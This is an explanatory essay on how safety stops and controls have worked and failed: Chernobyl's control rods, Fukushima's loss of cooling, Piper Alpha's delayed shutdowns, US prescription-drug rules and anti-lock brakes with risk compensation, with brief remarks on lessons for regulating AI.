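Two features of the reactor mattered most. The first was that steam absorbed fewer neutrons than the liquid cooling water, so in the reactor's condition that night, more boiling increased the power, which caused more boiling.

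The second was in the rods. A length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water, hung below the absorbing part of each rod. It kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, so that lowering the rod had a greater effect. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod began to descend, graphite replaced that water, and reactivity in the lower part of the core rose. Engineers call this the positive scram effect. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in, so at an even speed it would have needed about three seconds to push the water out of the bottom.

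The crew were testing a turbine as it slowed down. They had planned to hold the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but its power fell to 30 megawatts and they could restore only 200. At low power, xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel. To compensate, the operators had raised almost all the rods. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the computer that calculated this figure was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes each time and became unreliable during the test. The operators also thought the rule was there to keep the power evenly spread, and didn't know that breaking it made the reactor more sensitive to steam.

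An operator pressed the scram button at 01:23:40, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Three seconds later, alarms showed power above 530 megawatts and climbing fast. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* reports that bursting fuel channels lifted the plate above the core and jammed the control rods about halfway down.

The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably decisive, but the pumps were slowing down with the turbine, and the extra steam might have been enough to start the runaway by itself. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for it, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the report was wrong to say that the high flow of water had brought the coolant close to boiling at the bottom of the core. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the exact cause remains open.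 The IAEA thought this made little difference, because the flaw in the rods could have destroyed the reactor even if it did not do so that night.

Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the flaw in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but he made none. Apparently many people believed the conditions for it would never arise.

The operators had blocked a trip that would have acted when the turbine shut down. The 1986 report said this trip "would have saved the reactor", but INSAG-7 withdrew that claim. The trip would have inserted the same rods, and it might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

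### Fukushima: heat after the stop

When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, reactors 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi were running. All three shut down automatically within seconds, as designed, and their chain reactions stopped.

The fuel kept producing heat, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and go on decaying. No control rod affects this decay heat. A rough formula by the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner gives it as a share of the power before shutdown:

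P / P₀ ≈ 0.062 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

where t is the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After a year of operation, it gives about 1% an hour after shutdown and 0.44% a day after. Reactor 2 had been able to produce 2,381 megawatts of heat, so a day later it would still have been producing about 10.5 megawatts. That is enough to boil away some 17 tonnes of water an hour, and someone has to keep replacing it.

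The earthquake had cut the plant's outside power, but emergency diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the generators, the switchgear and many of the batteries. The three reactors had several separate power sources, but most were low enough for one wave to reach. Without cooling, all three cores melted over the next few days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three of the reactor buildings.

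One fail-safe device contributed to the loss of cooling. Reactor 1 had condensers that could cool it without pumps, by turning its steam back into water. A detection circuit was designed to close the condensers' valves if a pipe broke, to stop radioactive steam escaping, or if the circuit itself lost power. The operators had been switching the condensers on and off to avoid cooling the reactor too quickly, and the condensers were off when the wave arrived. The flood then cut power to the circuit, which signalled the valves to close. An investigation committee appointed by the Japanese government found that staff continued to believe for hours that the condensers were working.

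At reactor 2, by contrast, the valves of a steam-driven pump stayed open when they lost power, and the pump supplied water for almost three days without any controls. The safe position of a valve is closed if a pipe breaks, but open if the reactor has no other cooling.

### Piper Alpha: waiting for an order

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and pipelines connected it to several others. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers probably started a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing from its pipework. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded at about 22:00. The fires that followed killed 165 of the 226 people on board, along with two rescuers.

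Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and his report deals at length with what happened on the other platforms. Two of them, Tartan and Claymore, sent oil to shore through the same line as Piper. The control room operator on Piper pressed the emergency stop after the explosion, but the valve on Piper's oil line seems not to have closed tightly. *Piper Alpha*, by Macleod and Richardson, describes how oil from the other platforms flowed backwards through the valve onto the burning platform. The oil pooled and burned, heating the pipes that carried high-pressure gas.

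The first gas pipe, from Tartan, burst at about 22:20 and released about 3 tonnes of gas a second. Tartan began shutting down its oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00. More gas pipes burst at 22:50 and 23:20.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), summarizing Cullen's findings, explains that managers on the other platforms knew Piper had a problem but not how bad it was. They assumed that someone would tell them if they needed to stop. The explosion had knocked out Piper's radio room, so it couldn't send that message. *Piper Alpha*, on the website Human Factors 101, adds that the crews on Tartan and Claymore didn't feel they had the power to stop without an instruction from shore.

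A quicker response might not have saved the platform. Macleod and Richardson think that shutting the gas lines would almost certainly not have helped, because the lines held too much gas to empty in time. Stopping the oil probably would have made a difference. But they also consider Piper doomed once the first gas pipe burst, which left about 20 minutes to act. The managers would have had to respond almost immediately, on incomplete information.

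They had never practised responding to an emergency on another platform, and Piper itself had not held a full-scale shutdown drill in three years, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety.

Piper's fire pumps could start automatically, but the crew switched this off whenever divers were in the water, because the pumps could suck a diver towards the intake. Diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time. Other platforms switched off the automatic start only when divers were working close to the intakes, and an audit in 1983 had recommended ending Piper's stricter practice. After the explosion, smoke and fire kept anyone from reaching the pumps. Even if the pumps had run, they might have done little, since tests two months earlier had found about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit area blocked.

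Most of the crew went to the accommodation block, as they had been trained to do, and waited for instructions. At least 81 people died there. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that an order to escape by any means might have significantly reduced deaths in the block. Hansard (1990), the record of the debate, also shows that the government accepted Cullen's main proposal, which would require each operator to present the regulator with a "safety case" setting out its major hazards, how it controlled them and how people would get out.

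### Conditions for relying on a stop

Designers need to know the safe state of the machine and of everything connected to it. A lathe is safe once it stops moving. A reactor needs pumps, water and power long after it shuts down, and these have to survive whatever made the shutdown necessary. A platform connected to others by pipelines may be safe only if its neighbours stop as well.

Operators then have to test the stop under conditions like those in which they would need it. This can be expensive, so a refinery may move a valve only part of the way during a test to avoid interrupting production. The test shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not whether it would close tightly, as Piper's apparently failed to do. Tests are also of little use if nobody has to act on the results, as with the discovery at Ignalina.

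Having several backups does not make them independent. Chernobyl's operators used the same rods to adjust the power and to shut the reactor down, so their efforts to keep it running also weakened the emergency stop. People can share a cause of failure too. If every manager is waiting for a call from the same radio room, losing that room stops all of them from acting.

Finally, somebody on the spot needs clear authority to stop without asking. That means accepting some unnecessary stops, each of which would have lost Tartan or Claymore some hours of production. The decision is harder where stopping is itself dangerous. Some railways let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake for a short time, so that a burning train can leave a tunnel before it stops.

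## Prescription rules for medicines, 1938 to today

An emergency stop acts after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for a poisonous medicine that is already in people's homes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced such a case in October 1937. Patients had been safely taking sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, as tablets and powder. To make a liquid version, the chief chemist of the S.E. Massengill Company in Bristol, Tennessee, dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company sent 633 shipments around the country.

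Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched sales slips and questioned salesmen to find the remaining elixir. Some prescriptions identified the patient only by a note such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". The FDA recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. It could seize the product as misbranded because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to act.

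Many of the victims had a prescription. One doctor, A.S. Calhoun, had used sulfanilamide for years without trouble, but six of his patients died after he prescribed them the elixir. His judgment of his patients couldn't protect them because nobody had tested the product.

Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Marc Law, an economist at the University of Vermont, notes that earlier drafts of the act had no such requirement. Norway had already required approval before sale since 1928, according to *Less Is More*, a history of Norwegian drug policy.

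### How some drugs became prescription-only

Before 1938, Americans could buy any drug without a prescription unless it was a narcotic. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?* (1987), estimates that about a third of drug purchases were on a doctor's prescription anyway. The Harrison Narcotic Act, which took effect in March 1915, made everyone who sold opium or coca products register and keep detailed records. The review *Preventing and treating narcotic addiction* explains that these records helped officials enforce laws that already required prescriptions for these drugs.

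The 1938 act did not change this directly. A House committee had reported that the bill was "not intended to restrict in any way the availability of drugs for self-medication". The act required every label to carry adequate directions for use, but it let regulators make exemptions. Within months the FDA exempted any drug whose maker marked it for sale by prescription only and wrote the directions so that an ordinary person could not understand them. Under this exemption, a pharmacist who sold such a drug without a prescription broke the law.

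The new regulation let manufacturers decide which drugs to mark. *The FDA and Plan B* (Reilly, 2006), a legislative history of the prescription rule, reports that they marked many safe drugs as prescription-only because they could make more money that way. In 1944 the FDA tried to stop this by defining a prescription drug as one that experts did not generally recognise as safe and effective without a doctor's supervision. Any other drug had to carry ordinary directions and be available to everyone.

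Pharmacists still had to work out which labels to believe. Carl Durham and Hubert Humphrey, both pharmacists and members of Congress, proposed that the government publish a list of prescription drugs. Drug companies objected to giving an official so much discretion. At a hearing in 1951, Oscar Ewing, who ran the agency above the FDA, admitted that an official could put even aspirin on the list if the evidence at a hearing supported it. Congress dropped the list, and the Durham-Humphrey Amendment instead required a prescription for any drug that was unsafe without supervision "because of its toxicity or other potentiality for harmful effect" or because of how people had to use it. Manufacturers continued to make the initial decision about which drugs these were.

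Historians disagree about who created the prescription class of medicines. Peter Temin (1978), in *The Evolution of the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry*, attributes it to the FDA's regulation, and he returned to the subject in *The Origin of Compulsory Drug Prescriptions* (1979). On his account, officials turned a law about better labels into a restriction on what people could buy, with little discussion of whether the facts supported it. Harry Marks (1995), in *Revisiting 'The origins of compulsory drug prescriptions'*, examined the FDA's records and concluded that the industry had proposed the 1938 rules and the FDA had agreed to them. He sees the agency's later regulations as attempts to stop companies from abusing the prescription label.

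Marks has the better evidence on who started the prescription rule, and the profitable labelling that Reilly describes gives the companies a motive. But Temin's point about the rule's effects holds regardless of who proposed it. Once a drug required a prescription, its maker had to persuade doctors, who did not pay for it and often did not know its price, so demand became less sensitive to price. None of this shows that the rule was bad for patients, since a company can profit from a regulation that also protects them.

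The third change came in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA had not approved it. Germans could buy it without a prescription. In Britain doctors prescribed it, but they knew no more about the danger than their patients did. The Drug Amendments of 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA more control over trials. Reilly argues that the amendments also gave the agency the power to decide which drugs needed a prescription, because it now had to approve every new drug sold without one.

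Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 requirements had sharply reduced the number of new drugs. According to Law, Temin replied that much of the decline came before 1962, though later research has supported the view that FDA approval reduces the number of drugs available.

### From the laboratory to the patient

Suppose a woman has an infected wound. Before her doctor can prescribe a new antibiotic for it, the manufacturer has to test the drug in animals and then in people, and the FDA has to approve it for stated uses at stated doses. Approval means the FDA has found that the benefits outweigh the risks for patients like those in the trials. Her doctor, who needs a state licence, still has to judge whether she has a bacterial infection, is allergic to the drug or is pregnant.

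The pharmacist checks that the prescription is genuine, that the dose makes sense and that the drug won't react badly with anything else the patient takes. If the patient sees three doctors but uses one pharmacy, the pharmacist may be the only person who knows about all of her medicines. The pharmacy also keeps a record so it can find her if the manufacturer recalls the drug.

Monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale, because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. The antibiotic chloramphenicol destroys the bone marrow in perhaps one patient in 30,000. A trial with 3,000 patients would have about a 10% chance of producing even one case (1 − (1 − 1/30,000)^3,000). In 1952 an FDA investigation linked the drug to nearly 180 cases of serious blood disease, many of them fatal. Two years later the agency began a voluntary system for reporting bad reactions, according to its *Chronology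 of Drug Regulation in the United States*.

These checks are less independent than they look, because the doctor and the pharmacist both rely on the label, which is based mainly on the manufacturer's trials. When the opioid painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996, its FDA-approved label suggested that the drug's slow release would make abuse less likely, so thousands of doctors and pharmacists started with the same mistaken belief.

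Approved medicines can also be contaminated. Aronson points out in *When I use a word . . . Medicines regulation* that diethylene glycol has continued to poison patients, even though countries around the world now regulate medicines.

### Looser and stricter versions

The FDA regulates drugs and the states license doctors, so a doctor may legally prescribe an approved drug for a use that isn't on the label, which is called off-label use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that off-label use made up 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in American doctors' offices, and that 73% of it had little or no scientific support. Off-label use is often the only option for children or people with rare diseases, whom companies seldom include in trials. The limit to "stated uses" therefore restricts companies' advertising far more than doctors' prescribing.

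Rules are tighter for drugs that people take for pleasure or become addicted to. According to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, illegal sales of amphetamines and barbiturates took up more of the agency's enforcement work from the 1940s to the 1960s than all other drug problems combined. Since 1970, federal law has sorted such substances into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and doctors may not prescribe them. Patients need a new prescription each time they get a Schedule II drug, such as oxycodone, the opioid in OxyContin. Schedules III to V have progressively looser rules.

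A few drugs are so dangerous to some patients that the FDA attaches conditions to each sale. Thalidomide and the acne drug isotretinoin both cause severe birth defects. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and only doctors and pharmacies that register with a safety programme may supply it. Since 2006, isotretinoin's programme, iPLEDGE, has required patients, doctors and pharmacies to register. A woman who could become pregnant needs negative pregnancy tests before and during treatment and has to use contraception or abstain from sex. The pharmacist can't dispense the drug until the system authorises it, and can then supply only enough for 30 days. This is close to an interlock, but it depends on patients to use contraception correctly.

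### Do the controls reduce harm?

Many countries have laws requiring prescriptions but don't enforce them. To test whether enforcement saves lives, Peltzman compared nine mostly middle-income countries and territories that enforced prescription rules in the 1970s, including Argentina, Spain and Japan, with 13 that did not, including Chile, Greece and Thailand. Deaths from infectious diseases were four times as high in the second group, but those countries were also poorer. After adjusting for income and other differences, Peltzman found no statistically significant effect of enforcement.

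Deaths from poisoning were about the same in both groups. Since richer countries usually have fewer such deaths, he inferred that enforcement had raised them 50 to 100% above what they would otherwise have been. He suggested that people who treat themselves tend to choose mild drugs, but get stronger ones when the law sends them to a doctor. In his data, enforcement raised the use of drugs that need a prescription in the United States by more than half.

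The increase in poisoning is weak evidence because it appears only after adjusting for income. Countries that enforce their drug laws may also record causes of death better, which would make poisoning look more common there. With just 22 countries, the lack of a significant effect on infectious disease doesn't show that there was none, and data on a decade of deaths would miss much of the harm from antibiotic resistance, which builds up slowly and crosses borders. Peltzman called the evidence "crude and tentative". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to abolish prescription requirements, presents the 50 to 100% figure as the rise in American poisoning deaths after the United States introduced them, but in Peltzman's article it comes from comparing countries.

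Oregon and Mississippi provide a narrower test of prescription rules. Oregon in July 2006 and Mississippi in July 2010 began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people can turn into methamphetamine in a kitchen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2013 that the rule had probably helped to reduce the number of illegal laboratories. By 2011, the number found in Oregon had fallen by over 90% from its 2004 peak. In Mississippi, the number fell by more than half in about a year.

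Much of Oregon's decline in methamphetamine laboratories came after shops moved pseudoephedrine behind the counter but before the prescription rule. Mississippi's figures are also hard to interpret, because federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out in early 2011, and police may look less hard for laboratories they can't afford to clean up. Fewer laboratories means fewer fires and fewer children living among toxic fumes, but not necessarily less methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) estimated that milder limits on over-the-counter sales across the country cut the number of laboratories by 36%, but found little sign that people used less methamphetamine, which Mexican producers could also supply.

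Opioids provide more evidence about both records and substitutes. Most US states now keep a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs, which lets doctors see whether a patient has been getting the same pills elsewhere. Buchmueller and Carey (2018) compared states before and after they introduced these databases, using claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. The databases had no measurable effect unless the law required doctors to check them. In states with that requirement, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more doctors fell by about 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by about 15%.

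These results don't show how many patients stopped misusing opioids, because insurance claims leave out pills bought with cash or from a dealer, and most people on Medicare are over 65. Steven White (2019), in *Essays in Health Economics*, found that monitoring reduced opioid use at home but not in hospitals. He also found that monitoring had only modest effects on pain management, which is some reassurance that patients in pain still got treatment.

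Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) studied what happens when people who are already dependent on a drug lose access to it. In August 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin replaced its tablets with a version that was hard to crush and inject. Heroin deaths began to rise soon afterwards, and rose most in states where more people had been misusing OxyContin, as would be expected if the change pushed people towards heroin. Alpert and colleagues attribute up to 80% of the increase in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new tablets.

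That estimate assumes that nothing else affected those states differently at the same time. Florida closed many clinics that sold opioids freely, heroin became cheaper in some regions, and fentanyl arrived a few years later. The estimate is also for a change to the tablet rather than a prescription rule, although a rule that cut off dependent patients could have a similar effect. And it doesn't count people who never became addicted because the new tablets were less attractive, a benefit that would take years to reduce deaths.

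The isotretinoin programme should be easier to assess, because pregnancy is the outcome it is meant to prevent. Shin and colleagues (2011) examined the records of a large Californian health system and found 3.11 pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment before iPLEDGE and 2.67 afterwards. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, since there were only 29 pregnancies in total. The study also compared iPLEDGE with an earlier, looser programme, so it can't show what would happen with no programme.

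Tkachenko and colleagues (2019) counted pregnancies reported to the FDA nationwide. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006, the year iPLEDGE began, and ranged from 218 to 310 a year from 2011 to 2017. This apparent improvement is much larger, but the new registry probably inflated the peak by prompting people to report pregnancies that they would previously have missed. The counts also don't show how many women took the drug. In December 2021, a software change locked many patients and doctors out of iPLEDGE, and some patients had to interrupt their treatment.

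### When a prescription costs more than it saves

Some states forbid doctors to prescribe without first examining the patient in person. A visit takes time and money, so some people go without treatment instead. A study summarized on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist compared similar places with and without this rule. Under the rule, deaths from injury were 6.7% lower (2.5 fewer per 100,000 people), possibly because fewer people got drugs illegally. Deaths from disease were 1% higher (8.5 more per 100,000). On these figures, the rule causes about six more deaths per 100,000 people overall. But the 1% difference in disease deaths is small enough that it could come from an unmeasured difference between the places, so the net figure is much less certain than it looks.

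A prescription rule can also steer people towards a worse drug. The Cato Institute gives the example of antihistamines. For years Americans could buy the older ones, which cause drowsiness, off the shelf, but needed a prescription for newer and safer ones that don't.

Moving a drug to open sale can take years, as it did with the emergency contraceptive Plan B. The FDA approved it for prescription use in 1999. It works best soon after sex and has to be taken within 72 hours, so waiting for an appointment can mean taking it too late. The manufacturer applied to sell it without a prescription in 2003, but the FDA still had not made a final decision in May 2006. Officials worried that teenagers would have more sex and use fewer condoms. Reilly argues that the law allowed the agency to consider effects on behaviour only if they were reasonably probable, and that these effects were not. Sales without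 a prescription began later in 2006 for adults, and for all ages only in 2013, after a court order.

In 2023 the FDA allowed two medicines to be sold without a prescription. One, approved in March, was Narcan, a nasal spray containing naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose and does almost nothing to someone who hasn't taken opioids. A person who needs it is usually unconscious, so a friend or a stranger has to have it ready. Most states had already found ways around the prescription requirement, such as a general order that let pharmacists supply naloxone to anyone who asked. The price, around $45 for two doses, was still an obstacle, partly because insurers often don't pay for drugs bought over the counter.

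In July 2023 the agency approved Opill, the first daily contraceptive pill that Americans could buy without a prescription. Its active ingredient had been on the US market since 1973. The decision was harder than the one on naloxone, because women who have had breast cancer should not take Opill, and its effect depends on taking it at the same time each day. FDA staff also distrusted the manufacturer's main study, in which many participants reported taking more tablets than they had received. The agency's outside advisers had nevertheless voted 17 to 0 in favour. They were weighing mistakes with the pill against unplanned pregnancies among women who couldn't easily get a prescription. There was some evidence that women can check the risks themselves. A 2006 study cited by the Cato Institute found that women screening themselves for reasons not to take the pill were more thorough than gynaecologists.

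### What keeps a prescription effective

Medicines are physical products. A factory makes a known number of tablets, each tablet works once, and a patient who wants more has to come back. That is why the FDA could account for almost every gallon of the 1937 elixir. Any proposed "FDA for AI" would lack this advantage, because someone can copy a model's weights without using anything up.

Prescription rules also work only if doctors and pharmacists care more about their licences than about the next sale. Most do, but the rules give them something valuable to sell, which is access to restricted drugs. In 2010, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration, 90 of the 100 doctors who bought the most oxycodone in the United States were in Florida, where clinics handed out opioids for cash. The rules failed there even though all of those doctors were licensed, and began to work again only once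 state and federal authorities made losing a licence a real possibility.

Doctors have to be able to recognise and count the harm. Thalidomide caused malformations that were otherwise very rare, so a few alert doctors could connect them with the drug. If it had instead slightly raised the rate of a common illness such as heart disease, it might have stayed on sale for decades. Effects on behaviour are even harder to attribute to a drug, as the argument over Plan B showed.

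Prescription rules also have less control over medicines once they leave the pharmacy. In US surveys, around half of the people who misuse prescription painkillers say they got them from a friend or relative, often for free. Limiting the size of each prescription helps because it leaves fewer spare tablets at home, but patients with lasting pain then have to go back to the doctor more often.

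## Anti-lock brakes and risk compensation, 1978 to today

Unlike a prescription rule, which limits what people may do, anti-lock brakes (ABS) leave the driver free to decide when to brake and only correct how the car carries out the decision. Mercedes-Benz began selling the first modern electronic version, made by Bosch, in 1978. It did very well on test tracks, but for years researchers struggled to show that it was saving as many lives as expected. One explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety measure has made each act safer. If that happens with AI, better safeguards could lead companies and users to do more dangerous things with it.

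### Slip, grip and stopping distance

When a car rolls freely, the surface of each tyre moves at the same speed as the car. Braking slows the wheel, so the tyre starts to slip against the road. Engineers define slip as

λ = (v − ωr) / v

where v is the car's speed, ω the rate at which the wheel turns (in radians per second) and r its radius, so that ωr is the speed of the tyre's surface. Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the tyre's surface at 25.5, the slip is 0.15.

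On most paved roads, grip increases quickly with slip, peaks at a slip of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 and then declines. This makes hard braking unstable. Past the peak, the road no longer grips the tyre well enough to keep the wheel turning against the brake, so the wheel slows further, loses more grip and can lock in a fraction of a second. A skilled driver on a familiar surface can stay near the peak by feel, but most people in an emergency brake too timidly or too hard.

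ABS keeps each wheel near the peak by repeating a short cycle:

1. Sensors measure how fast each wheel is turning. The controller uses all of them to estimate the speed of the car, which it can't measure directly.
2. If a wheel slows much more sharply than the car could, the controller stops the brake pressure at that wheel from rising. If the wheel still keeps slowing, the controller releases some of the pressure.
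3. The wheel speeds up again, the controller restores the pressure, and the cycle starts over.

The driver has to keep pressing firmly throughout, even though the pedal vibrates and the system makes a noise.

Leaving out the driver's reaction time, a car on a level road stops in a distance of d = v² / (2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second):

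- If μ = 0.8, the car stops in 27.8² ÷ (2 × 0.8 × 9.81) ≈ 49 metres.
- If μ = 0.7, it stops in 27.8² ÷ (2 × 0.7 × 9.81) ≈ 56 metres.

The first value is plausible for tyres near their peak grip on dry asphalt, and the second for locked tyres on the same road. The car with locked wheels would need 7 metres more to stop, and would still be moving at about 35 km/h at the point where the other car had stopped.

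Steering can matter more than stopping distance. Friction on a locked tyre acts against the direction of its slide, whichever way the driver steers, so a car with locked front wheels goes straight on. Suppose a lorry drops a crate 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h. The car can't stop in time with or without ABS. But if its tyres can accelerate it sideways at half of g, it moves 2 metres to one side in about 0.9 seconds, while travelling only 25 metres forward.

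On gravel or fresh snow, a locked wheel pushes up a wedge of loose material that helps stop the car. With ABS the wheels keep turning and the wedge doesn't form, so the car takes longer to stop, although the driver can still steer.

### Test tracks and Munich taxis

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested ABS in Ohio between 1988 and 1991. The tests included 14 vehicles with ABS on all four wheels, and expert drivers braked as hard as they could with the system on and then off. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), a later study for NHTSA, summarizes the results. With ABS on, no vehicle turned sideways in any of 494 straight-line stops. With ABS off on wet Jennite, a slippery road sealant, vehicles turned in 72 of 88 stops, 11 times by more than 45 degrees.

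The effect on stopping distance varied more:

| Surface | Median change in stopping distance with ABS |
|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 5% shorter |
| Wet asphalt or concrete | 14% shorter |
| Wet Jennite | 43% shorter |
| Wet epoxy (about as slippery as ice) | 10% shorter |
| Gravel | 28% longer |

These drivers knew they had to press the brake hard and steer gently, but Kahane and Dang point out that an average driver in a panic might do neither.

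The best early test in real traffic took place in Munich, where Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS. Random assignment matters because cautious people may be more likely to choose ABS. They were testing the prediction, based on the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk, that ABS would not reduce accidents in the long run, because it did not change how much risk drivers were willing to accept. Their paper, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, uses accident records from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving and attitudes from 1985 and 1986.

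The taxis had 747 accidents over the three years, according to Wilde's later account. Cars with ABS had a slightly higher accident rate than the others, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which taxis had ABS, found that drivers with ABS took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more conflicts with other traffic. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

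Accounts of the study differ on whether ABS made the accidents less serious. Wilde reported no difference in severity. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, a 1998 General Motors paper, Evans says that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were milder than the ones it seemed to prevent, so ABS may have reduced harm overall.

Taxi drivers also have more to gain from speed than most people, since a shorter trip leaves time for another fare. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) found that, in a different group of taxi drivers, those with ABS followed the vehicle in front more closely. The Munich result is good evidence that some drivers compensate for ABS, but it doesn't show how much ordinary commuters compensate.

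### Crashes on ordinary roads

The first broad evidence came from insurance data. In January 1994 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American research body funded by insurers, compared 1992 car models that had ABS with the 1991 versions that did not. It found little or no difference in the number or cost of claims. In Canadian data that Evans cites, claims were 9% less frequent but cost 10% more on average, so the total cost barely changed (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00). But many claims are for low-speed collisions in which ABS never activates, so claims data can hide its effects on serious crashes.

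Later that year, NHTSA published an analysis of fatal crashes that compared the last two model years without ABS to the first two with it. It used crashes between vehicles on dry roads as a control group, assuming that ABS hardly affected them. The cars without ABS had 431 fatal rollovers and collisions with fixed objects, and 1,021 fatal crashes in the control group, a ratio of 0.422. The cars with ABS had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.540. The second ratio is 28% higher, so ABS appeared to increase fatal run-off-road crashes by 28%. It also appeared to reduce fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads by 24%, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, another insurers' research body, also found a 28% increase in fatal run-off-road crashes.

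Evans found that ABS also created a risk for other drivers. In police records from five states, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle in front on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room, and in the early 1990s that driver usually didn't have ABS. This risk should have shrunk as ABS became common.

Kahane and Dang had 13 years of data, from 1995 to 2007, and could separate the types of crash more reliably. They compared the same makes and models with and without ABS. The control group consisted mostly of cars that had been standing still, moving slowly or blamelessly involved in someone else's crash. These are their estimates for passenger cars:

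| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet or icy roads | All severities, all roads | All severities, wet or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | no change | +8% | +8% |
| Hitting another vehicle, driver at fault | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |

ABS prevents many ordinary collisions, especially on slippery roads, but has almost no net effect on deaths. It is associated with a statistically significant increase in fatal run-off-road crashes. The increase is largest on wet and icy roads, where ABS activates most often and where it performed so well in track tests. Kahane and Dang wrote that they still had no convincing explanation for the increase.

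### Why the benefit was smaller than expected

The economist Sam Peltzman, who later compared countries' prescription rules, made risk compensation famous in 1975. He studied the seat belts and other safety equipment that the United States had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that this equipment should have cut road deaths substantially, but Peltzman found no overall reduction. He argued that drivers responded to safer cars by driving faster or less carefully, so fewer occupants died in each crash, but there were more crashes and more pedestrians died. In his theory this is a reasonable choice, because drivers want to arrive sooner as well as safely, and a safer car makes driving fast less dangerous for them.

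Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis. He argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it, as a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature. If he is right, only measures that change the target would reduce accidents in the long run.

A small increase in speed can cancel the gain from better brakes. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so raising the friction coefficient μ from 0.7 to 0.8 lets a driver go √(0.8/0.7) ≈ 1.07 times as fast and stop in the same distance. Somebody who responds to ABS by driving at 107 km/h instead of 100 loses the whole reduction in stopping distance, and any crash will happen at a higher speed.

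In the mid-1990s, NHTSA and the car industry looked into several other explanations for the extra run-off-road crashes:

- Drivers might pump the pedal, as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes, or let go when it vibrated.
- A frightened driver might swerve. Without ABS the locked wheels ignore the swerve, but with ABS the car obeys and may leave the road.
- A car that has already left the road takes longer to stop on loose ground.
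- Some models became sportier or more powerful at about the time they got ABS.

NHTSA interviewed drivers, tested them in a simulator and recorded their driving over long periods. It found little evidence that ABS made them more aggressive, and the only significant problem it identified was that owners did not understand the system. From 1995 the agency and the industry ran a campaign with the slogan "Stomp, stay, and steer".

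Harless and Hoffer (2002), in *The antilock braking system anomaly*, also favoured misuse over risk compensation as the explanation. They found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with ABS had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. The increase disappeared in the data for 1996 to 1998, which they attributed to drivers learning how the brakes worked. But people who drive drunk may also be the most inclined to take more risks when they have better brakes, so the result doesn't rule out compensation as firmly as Harless and Hoffer suggest.

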